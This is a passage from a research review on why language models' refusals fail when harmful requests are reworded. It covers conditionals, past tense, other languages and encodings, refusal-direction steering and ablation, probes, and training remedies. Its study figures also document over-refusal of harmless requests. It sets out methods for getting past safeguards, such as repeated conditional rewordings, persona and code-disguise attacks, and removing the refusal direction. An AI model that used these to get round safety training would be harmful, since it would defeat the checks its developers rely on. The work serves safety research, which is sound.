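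A low rate of harmful answers does not always mean that a model is refusing. When Xie and colleagues encoded the requests with four codes, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, most models responded with nonsense, which the judge counts as a refusal. Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 67% to almost nothing. GPT-4o's rate rose by 12 and 16 points for the two codes it could read and fell by 20 and 30 points for the other two. A more capable model can understand requests in more forms, and its refusals have to cover all of them.

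### Eight grammatical forms

The most careful test of how grammatical form affects refusals is by Klerings and colleagues (2026). They tested 16 open-weight models, two sizes from each of eight families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had ten tries at each request in each of the eight forms, and an answer counted as a failed refusal only if WildGuard labeled it both compliant and harmful. Because commands also got ten tries, the comparison avoids the doubt about the baseline in the past-tense study.

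In all 16 models, the best-of-ten rate was highest for conditionals, which present the request as a hypothetical case. The request for a fake doctor's note, for example, might become "If someone needed a fake doctor's note, how would they write one?" The rate was higher for conditionals than for commands by 15 points in the most robust model, Tulu 3 70B, and by 71 points in the least robust, Apertus 8B.

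Apertus 8B would have looked safe in a test that used only commands, which it refused on 94% of tries.

Picking the worst of seven forms after the fact tends to exaggerate a gap, because that form is partly the worst by chance. To address this, Klerings and colleagues redrew the set of requests at random 10,000 times and chose the worst form again each time. The gap remained in every model. The conditional form also came last 16 times out of 16, which is even stronger evidence that the gap is real, because different forms would have come last for different models by chance.

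Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The gap was wider in the larger model in three of the eight families (Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek). In Gemma-2, it fell from 60 points in a model with 2 billion weights (2B), which the researchers studied separately, to 25 in the 9B model, then widened again in the 27B. Some pairs also differ in more than size. The smaller Llama is version 3.1 and the larger is 3.3, so the developer may have changed the safety tuning between them.

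The published counts by form for Gemma-2 2B come from a simpler test, in which the model gave only its most probable response to each wording. The researchers also ran this test on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
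| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Even when worded as conditionals, 76 of the 100 harmful requests got no harmful answer on a single try. This model still refuses requests that aren't worded as commands, but less reliably, and ten tries are enough to expose the weakness.

Rewording also changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Commands had 25 refusals and statements had 30, the most of any phrasing, while the conditional had 8. So the conditional makes refusal less likely whether or not a request is harmful, rather than specifically hiding harm from the model. Some users with legitimate questions would benefit from phrasing them as conditionals.

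With only 100 requests, small differences in the table, such as the six-point gap between past-tense and present-tense questions, could easily be chance. Klerings and colleagues do, however, report that the past tense has an effect beyond that of asking a question. The test is also limited to English, and WildGuard's label does not show that an answer would have satisfied the original command.

These results seem to conflict with SORRY-Bench, where turning commands into questions either lowered the share of requests that models answered or barely changed it. Part of the difference is in how many commands the models answered to begin with. The three SORRY-Bench models whose rates fell most, by 8 to 13 points, had answered 35% to 68% of the commands. The rates of the other five changed by at most 2 points. Gemma-2 2B had answered no commands, so its rate could only rise.

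Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording the 440 requests as questions makes a model answer 40 that it used to refuse and refuse 40 that it used to answer, its average stays the same even though 80 decisions have changed. Averaging one try per form over the whole set would miss this, while ten tries per form would catch many of the new failures. The newer study is therefore a better guide than SORRY-Bench to what a persistent user can get, but a worse guide to what an average user gets.

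### Where refusal carries over

Developers can't train a model on every wording, so refusing a new request depends on generalisation, which mostly works. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports more than 3,200 runs in which two GPT-4-series models received prompts that normally lead to a refusal, altered slightly without changing their meaning. Both models refused more than 94% of the time. But for about a third of the original prompts, at least one version was not refused. Addepalli and colleagues found similar results for plain paraphrases.

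Models complied with requests for text, such as a ransom note to go with an attack, much more often than with requests for working malware, which they never wrote. This seems to conflict with the past-tense study, where hacking was one of the easiest topics to get answers on. The results probably differ because a question about how people used to break into systems can be answered in general terms, without writing code.

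Refusal can also carry over between languages. This is more surprising than carrying over between tenses, because a translation may share no words with the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024. Dang and colleagues found that preference training in English improved models' behaviour in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach found the same for training against toxic text, which is close to refusal but not identical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents an idea in much the same way in two languages but has to represent the past and present tenses differently. Their experiments did not test this claim about the model's internals.

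In SORRY-Bench, how well refusals carry over from English to other languages varies a great deal between models. GPT-4o answered 30% of the requests in English and between 26% and 32% in each of the five other languages. Gemma 7B still refused fairly reliably in French and Chinese, but the share of requests it answered rose from 18% in English to between 73% and 78% in Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam. It had learned those three languages well enough to answer requests in them, but its refusal training had not carried over. GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Llama-3 models showed the same pattern less strongly.

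Mistral 7B's rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 67% in English to 9% in Malayalam. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's weak Malayalam, and the same explanation applies to Vicuna and OpenChat. A multilingual safety score is hard to interpret unless the test also checks whether the model can do harmless tasks in each language.

### Current frontier models

The tests in system cards, the safety reports developers publish on their newest models, don't measure how often refusals fail when a request is reworded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave no harmful help on 94.67% of them. In Anthropic's app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Anthropic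 ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model also refused almost none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects (0% and 0.34%), so it did not get these scores by refusing everything.

These scores are high and cover a range of languages that few academic tests include. But the card gives one average for all seven languages, which could hide a weak result in one of them. It also doesn't pair different wordings of the same request, so readers can't tell whether the failures come from a few requests that the model always answers or from a few wordings of every request.

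Anthropic's reviewers found the model somewhat more open than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Adding a stated purpose changes a request more than changing its tense does, but the 2024 results also involved an appeal to history. Anthropic says the app's system prompt partly corrects the problem. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, so these figures describe an older model.

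OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on deliberate attacks. Other models wrote the test prompts with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so they test whether refusal generalises. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of prompts, since attacks designed to beat older models will make those models look worse.

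Neither card's tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks include a paraphrase test, in which the developer gives a model the same request in several ordinary wordings and compares the model's decisions. Tests of resistance to attacks can't replace a paraphrase test, since GPT-4o withstood optimised strings but answered questions put in the past tense. In one outside study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), single persuasive rewordings succeeded on 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5.

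Karne counted the requests that Gemma 4 refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. This is the closest thing to a paraphrase test on a recent model. Nobody has published a comparable count for Astra or the current Claude models, though anyone with ordinary access to them could make one.

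## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may refuse a harmful request but answer a reworded version for either of two reasons. The new wording may hide the harm, so that the model processes the request much like a harmless one, or the model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse. The harmful-answer rate does not distinguish between these cases, although the first requires teaching the model to recognise harm in more wordings and the second requires making it refuse more reliably when it does recognise harm.

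Researchers try to distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse by reading the model's activations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. These activations can reflect only that token and the text before it. Chat software also adds a few fixed tokens, called the template, between the user's message and the reply. By the last token of the message, the model has processed the whole request, but it still has to go through the template before it starts to answer.

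### The refusal direction

A single direction in the activations controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. To calculate it, they took a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

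r = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) over p in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(p) over p in B

Here x(p) is the activation for prompt p. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The dot product r̂ · x, which we can call the refusal signal, measures how far an activation x lies along that direction.

Researchers can raise this signal while the model runs by adding a multiple of r to the activations, or lower it by subtracting one. They can also remove the direction by replacing x with x − (r̂ · x) r̂, which sets the signal to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

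Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Value | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Harmless average | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Harmless average plus r | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Harmful average minus r | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Either average with the direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

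Removing the direction moves the harmful and harmless averages to the same point, so later layers can't use the difference between them. A reworded harmful request might have the activation (3, 2) and a signal of 3.4, which is closer to the harmless average. A model whose refusals depended on this signal might therefore answer the request.

Adding the direction made the 13 models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Removing it had little effect on scores in most tests of ability. An exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In a later replication, Gemma-2 9B's score on it fell from 61.1 to 52.8. These changes last only while the researchers intervene, whereas abliteration makes a similar change permanent by editing the weights.

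The direction r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because the harmful requests in H are also the ones a tuned model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent something like harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average for prompts the model didn't refuse from the average for prompts it refused. The result is closer to a direction for refusal itself, but the refused prompts will usually be the more harmful ones too.

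### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to test whether activations represent harmfulness or refusal. They had noticed that tuned models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message were missing. This suggested that refusal forms while the model processes those tokens.

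They therefore compared activations at the last token of the message and the last token of the template. At each position, they found the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the message, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, and harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster. At the end of the template, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, and the same mistakes were closer to the harmless cluster.

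Subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones gives a second direction, for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to show that the two do different things.

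In one test, the model reads what a user wants and must answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a user who wants to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a user who wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words that express refusal, even when such a word means that the request is harmless. If it represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

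A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They also counted refusals in their other steering tests by matching phrases. The results are therefore better evidence about how a response begins than about whether the model withholds help.

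These findings support the second explanation for some attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts designed to get past refusals produced a low refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of prompt. They also built a classifier from Qwen2's harmfulness activations. It identified as harmful 75% of the persuasive prompts that had led the model to give harmful answers, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. So for most of these prompts, Qwen2 gave a harmful answer even though its activations contained information about the harm.

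Other attacks do lower the harm signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to play an unrestricted persona | High | Low |
| Having another model rewrite the request | Low | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low |

Rewriting by another model is the closest of these to ordinary paraphrase, although the rewrites can also add context or a false purpose. The low harm signal suggests that the model did not recognise these prompts as harmful. The high refusal signal is harder to explain, since the model answered them. It also doesn't fit the researchers' broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and it shows that one measurement of this signal isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

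Chua and colleagues also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. By this measure, the harm signal in answers to the persona and rewriting attacks was about as high as in other harmful answers. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. But they calculated this version of the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high score may mean only that the answer resembles other harmful text.

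### Is one direction enough?

Comparing averages yields only one direction per layer and position, even if the model has several ways to produce a refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for others. They adjusted a direction until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests with as little change as possible to its answers to harmless ones.

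They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no negative λ, also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, though a growing share of the directions worked poorly as they added dimensions.

Perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. Removing one of them in early layers also weakened another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set the stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met it. In Gemma-2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the standard refusal direction.

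This is good evidence that researchers can interfere with refusal in more than one way, but weaker evidence that the model uses several independent mechanisms when it processes ordinary text. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated using the standard direction. They did show that text alone can affect one of the new directions, but only with nonsense strings optimised to suppress it.

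Different reasons for refusing also give different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories, such as requests for help with crime, questions with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. Their directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the three models tested refuse nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in style, with one direction leading to remarks about not being human and another to warnings about illegality. At the strengths used in the main comparison, the models also refused close to 100% of harmless requests, so the comparison could reveal little about whether some directions were more selective than others.

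Removing directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the direction for any one category ended 0% to 14% of refusals on a shared test set, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81%. This supports both sides of the dispute, because a single direction had a broad effect, but only when it was calculated from a broad enough set of examples.

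Requests in different categories also differ in topic and wording, which could account for some of the differences between directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer, a request it shouldn't answer, and a slightly edited version of each that it should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

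Son and colleagues add that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This is the same result in another form, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.75 always have a similarity of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94, with the line halfway between them. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71 by this measure.

One direction is often enough to control refusal, but it doesn't capture everything the model represents about a request or all of the model's reasons for refusing. When rewording a request weakens the signal along that direction, some of the information may remain elsewhere.

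### Probes across grammatical forms

Attacks such as personas and disguised code change much more than grammar. Klerings and colleagues tested whether harm remains readable when only grammar changes, using their eight grammatical forms of JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests.

They trained a probe on 70% of the requests, all worded as commands. At each layer, they averaged each request's activations over all tokens, subtracted the overall training average, and then averaged the results separately for harmful and harmless requests. A new request's score at each layer is its cosine similarity with the harmful average minus its cosine similarity with the harmless one. The probe averages these scores over the layers and classifies the request as harmful if the result is at least zero.

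The researchers then tested the probe on the remaining 30% of requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy was about 70% on commands and similar on the other forms, while the share of requests that got harmful answers varied widely between forms. They conclude that the models still recognise harm when the grammar changes and that something else must cause the failed refusals.

The evidence for this conclusion is moderate. A probe with 70% accuracy is only 20 points better than guessing. The test is hard because the harmless requests cover the same topics as the harmful ones, and a better probe might be more accurate on the same activations. But each test set has only about 60 requests, so the standard error is about six points and a small drop in accuracy would be easy to miss.

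The probe's overall accuracy might also stay the same even if rewording made every request look milder, because the probe would miss more harmful requests but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. This is plausible because conditionals made Gemma-2 2B refuse fewer requests of both kinds. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests in each form would show whether this happened.

The probe may also be detecting vocabulary. A change in grammar keeps most of the content words, and averaging over all tokens preserves much of the information about them. A probe that detected words such as "hack" would therefore work equally well on every grammatical form, whether or not the model represented the user's intent.

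Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain the information, and refusal might not depend on it. To find out what affects refusal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the response changes.

### Strengthening and weakening a command feature

Klerings and colleagues did this in Gemma-2 2B using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Another model had labelled the features according to the texts that activate them.

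The researchers started by looking for features in the first five layers that would raise the refusal signal in a later layer. For each harmful conditional that the model had answered, they calculated how the signal would respond to small changes in the earlier activations, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the changes that would raise it. They used requests that the model had answered because they could learn less about what triggers refusal from small changes once a model already refuses.

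Next, they used a separate collection of ordinary text and kept the features that were more active in commands than in conditionals. They picked the features with labels about grammar or phrasing from the 50 highest-ranked in each layer. The main one is labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

The model had given harmful answers to 97 requests across the seven forms other than commands. Strengthening this feature made it refuse all of them. Strengthening each of three randomly chosen features by the same amount made it refuse 18.21% of these requests on average. Strengthening features related to instructions made Qwen2.5 7B refuse 97% of the harmful requests it had answered, and Llama-3.1 8B refuse 98%.

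The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. When the researchers weakened the feature on the 100 harmful commands that Gemma had refused, the model stopped refusing 23, but only 8 of those responses were harmful. In one of the other 15, Gemma was asked to argue for killing older people and instead wrote about how much the world would lose without them.

Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. These requests are on sensitive topics, so the model may already have been close to refusing them. The command form alone doesn't seem to cause refusals, since three other models refused at most 1% of everyday requests worded as commands.

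The random features are a weak comparison. Klerings and colleagues chose the command feature partly because it was predicted to raise the refusal signal, but they did not choose the random features on that basis. The gap between 100% and 18% shows that the selection worked, but not that grammar is the reason. A better control would be features with an equally strong predicted effect on refusal and no connection to grammar.

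Results for the other selected features also make the label less certain. Strengthening two features for phrases beginning with "how to", which are common in questions, produced refusal rates of 91% and 96%. Strengthening one for requests for information produced a rate of 78%. The features may all represent requests for instructions, a broader category than the grammar of commands.

Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. The researchers strengthened the main feature at every token of the prompt by about one and a half times its normal maximum. To weaken it, they pushed it below zero, which it can't reach on its own. Very strong steering lowered the refusal signal again, probably because it corrupted the activations, so they chose strengths that avoided this. But even a coherent response doesn't show that the model would behave the same way at normal activation levels.

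An experiment closer to ordinary rewording would start with a request that the model answers when it is phrased as a conditional, then set the feature to the value it has when the same request is phrased as a command. If the model then refused, the loss of this feature would explain the original failure to refuse. The published experiments show that features related to instructions can cause refusals, but they don't show how much of the difference between commands and conditionals these features explain.

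### Harm stays readable when refusal weakens

The clearest evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing comes from changing the model while keeping the requests the same. Further training on harmless data can weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it also damages the representation of harm, using 138 further-trained versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The training data were general instructions, coding tasks, mathematics problems and medical questions.

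They trained probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its further-trained versions. This tests whether information about harm can still be read from the activations in the same way. New probes might have found that information even if it had moved to a different part of the activations.

In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table compares these versions with the rest at the two positions Zhao and colleagues studied. Separation is the distance between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 1 means the separation is the same as in the original model.

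| Median result | End of message | End of template |
|---|---|---|
| Separation where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Separation where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |

All 138 versions still represented harmful and harmless requests differently at the end of the message, including one version that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not moved. Versions whose refusal had weakened more also lost more of the separation between the two at this position (rank correlation −0.87).

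The same pattern held for individual requests. Scores are scaled so that the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the end of the template, the requests that a version answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the message, the answered requests scored 0.95, so the model represented them as about as harmful as before even though it answered them.

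The probes exaggerate how clearly models represent harm. Cao and colleagues drew harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may also differ in style. Pairs of equal length gave the same result, but the probes were less accurate on requests from other collections, even in the original models. In models whose refusal had weakened, the probes also lost some separation between harmful and harmless requests from these other collections at the end of the message. The median separation there was 0.84, compared with 0.46 at the end of the template.

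Some of the change at the end of the template is unrelated to harm. Further training changes how a model begins its answers, and the model starts generating them from this position. A probe for request length also separated requests less well there, though its decline followed refusal less closely. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the weaker refusals. The activations at this position may just reflect how likely the model is to refuse.

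This study shows that recognition and refusal don't always match, but it doesn't show that this happens when a user changes the grammar of a request. To test that, researchers could take separate readings at the end of the message and the end of the template for all eight forms. Klerings and colleagues averaged over the tokens, and Cao and colleagues didn't vary the wording.

### How harm and form combine

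Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate", in which harm and the form of a command both contribute. If refusal strictly required both, a model would never refuse harmful conditionals. But Gemma-2 2B gave no harmful answer to most harmful conditionals, and weakening the command feature ended only 23 of its 100 refusals of commands. A weighted sum fits these results better. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse when its weighted scores for harm and form add up to at least 4.

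| Request | Harm | Form | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 3 | 2 | 5 | Refusal |
| The same request as a conditional | 3 | 0 | 3 | Answer |
| More obviously harmful conditional | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refusal |
| Harmless command on a sensitive topic | 2 | 2 | 4 | Refusal |
| The same request as a conditional | 2 | 0 | 2 | Answer |
| Everyday command | 0 | 2 | 2 | Answer |

This would explain why rewording gets past only some refusals, and why commands also lead to more refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Form matters most for requests near the boundary. A disguise that lowers the harm score could also get an answer, as attacks that use code seem to do. Both explanations for failed refusals can therefore be right for different rewordings.

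The sum is only a rough description, and nobody has measured its weights. For changes in grammar, the probe and steering results together suggest that models often still represent the harm but decide whether to refuse partly by the request's grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most requests are commands.

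## Which training makes refusals hold across wordings

Training on more varied wordings makes a model refuse reworded requests more reliably. In one experiment, it cut the rate of harmful answers to requests phrased as conditionals from 85% to 8%. But each method researchers have tested fails on some kinds of rewording, makes the model refuse more harmless requests, or does both.

### Mismatched generalisation

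In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes being helpful conflict with being safe. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities cover more kinds of text than its safety training does. A model learns to understand conditionals, slang and Tamil in pretraining, but its safety examples may include few harmful requests in those forms, leaving it able to understand requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

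This explanation fits many of the measured failures, such as Gemma 7B's harmful answers in Tamil. But it is easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher can attribute almost any failed refusal to a gap in the safety data. Predicting failures in advance is a better test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination lies further from the safety examples. For ordinary rewordings, researchers can check the training data for the gap.

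Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each English prompt in three open training sets as a command or a question. The table gives the share of commands.

| Training stage | Olmo 3 | Tulu 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| Preference training or similar | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84% | 60% | – |

Between 96% and 97% of the prompts were in the active voice. The researchers didn't count conditionals, the form that most often gets past refusals.

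These counts are only moderate evidence about refusal because they cover all the prompts, most of which have ordinary answers. In the safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, commands and questions are more evenly balanced, yet both families still refuse commands more reliably than other forms. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the many commands in the rest of the data. But those commands have ordinary answers, so they would seem to teach a model to answer commands rather than refuse them.

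The three families don't follow the expected order either. Apertus has the smallest share of commands in instruction tuning, but its 8B model had the largest gap between commands and conditionals of all 16 models tested. The families differ in many other ways, so this mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, but it means the counts can't establish it.

### Commands only or varied grammar

Changing the training data is a more direct test. Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a tenth of Tulu 3's instruction-tuning data. The first version had no safety examples, the second had harmful requests worded only as commands, and the third had the same requests in varied grammatical forms. They limited safety examples to 1% of the data for the second and third versions, down from about 10% in the original set, because instruction tuning on its own tends to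 cause more over-refusal.

The table gives the best-of-ten rates on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 68% | 56% | 10% |
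| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training models to refuse commands reduced their compliance with other wordings by very different amounts. Compliance fell from 27% to 5% for requests worded as statements, but only from 90% to 85% for those worded as conditionals. The model that still complied with 85% of conditionals would have scored perfectly on a test containing only commands.

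Training on varied grammar lowered the average rate over the eight forms from 41% to 12%, though it raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%. The paper's introduction reports that the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but 8% is the new rate for conditionals. The third model's worst-case rate is the 23% for commands.

Klerings and colleagues suggest two reasons for this drawback. The third version was trained on fewer harmful commands, because other forms had replaced them, and most of the ordinary training data still consisted of commands with helpful answers. An experiment that added the new forms without removing any commands would help show which reason matters more. If it is the first, a developer could avoid the drawback by using more safety examples.

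The third model was trained on every form in the test, and the same Llama model wrote the rewordings for both training and testing. The results therefore show that a developer can protect against a known form, but not that training on varied forms protects against forms missing from the training data. To show that, researchers would have to leave one form out of training and test the model on it.

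The second and third versions scored about the same on tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and following instructions. None of those tests measures over-refusal, but harmful answers to commands rose, so the third version probably did not simply refuse more of everything. Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about the cause, not as a complete remedy, because any training set will have other biases.

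They also tested two defences designed for other attacks. The first trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful response. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 points to 19. The second, called circuit breakers, scrambles a model's activations when it starts to process harmful content. It worked well on commands in a Llama and a Mistral model, but other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals without triggering the scrambling. Both models also refused more harmless requests.

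### Adding refusals in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a narrower fix on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the benchmark's other 50 requests. They kept these refusal examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data from about 900 to about 19,000.

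| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense requests answered, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense requests answered, Llama-3 judge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The extra training worked on new requests, so the model had learned more than to refuse 50 particular topics. The best mix of training data depends on how a developer weighs answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. With 2% refusals in the mix, the model still answered about a quarter of the harmful requests within 20 tries. With 5%, it answered none but refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off.

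Refusals learned from questions about the past had spread to the harmless test requests, which are commands. Half of those commands share a topic with a harmful request from the training set, which may have raised the refusal rate.

A more serious gap is that the test includes no harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse every past-tense question about crime would score perfectly in the middle two columns, even though it would also refuse a history student's harmless questions. The ordinary conversations might keep a model from learning this, but a researcher would have to ask harmless historical questions on the same topics to find out.

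### From one form to another

The past-tense experiment tested only direct and past-tense requests, so it can't show whether the protection from training extends to other forms. An older study trained on questions and tested on commands, the reverse of the study by Klerings and colleagues.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained early Llama and Falcon models on the mix. Without any safety examples, the 7B Llama model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make its responses much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests. This was early evidence that a model can learn to refuse from very little data.

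The researchers took harmful questions from a collection and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite them as commands. They compared models trained on the questions, the commands, or an even mix of both. The model trained on questions followed harmful commands more often than the model trained on commands, while the model trained on the mix gave relatively safe responses. An automatic scorer rated how harmful each response was, so the comparison doesn't show what share of responses were harmful.

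Together, the two studies suggest that refusals carry over only partly from commands to questions and from questions to commands. Training on one form gives some protection in others, but the amount is hard to predict. In the Llama-3.1 experiment, statements and conditionals were about equally absent from the commands-only training, but their refusal rates ended 80 points apart.

### Over-refusal as the same error in reverse

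A model that relies on wording can refuse harmless requests as well as fail to refuse reworded harmful ones. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some ask about killing weeds or shooting a photo, and others use figurative phrases such as "kill time".

Bianchi and colleagues tested their 7B Llama model on 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from an early version of XSTest. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model refused or otherwise overreacted to more than half of the prompts. Adding safety examples made the model safer, but it also made the model rely more on words such as "kill". Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples that sound harmful.

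*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a model that learns to refuse help with a fake testimonial video might also refuse harmless requests that mention making a video or begin with "Can you help me". The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and called what remained a refusal trigger. They also wrote versions of the triggers with fewer details.

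They then trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses. The training minimised

α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

where α sets the weight of the refusals. When α = 1, the model learns only from refusals.

| Test requests | Refused before training | Refused with α = 1 | Refused with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
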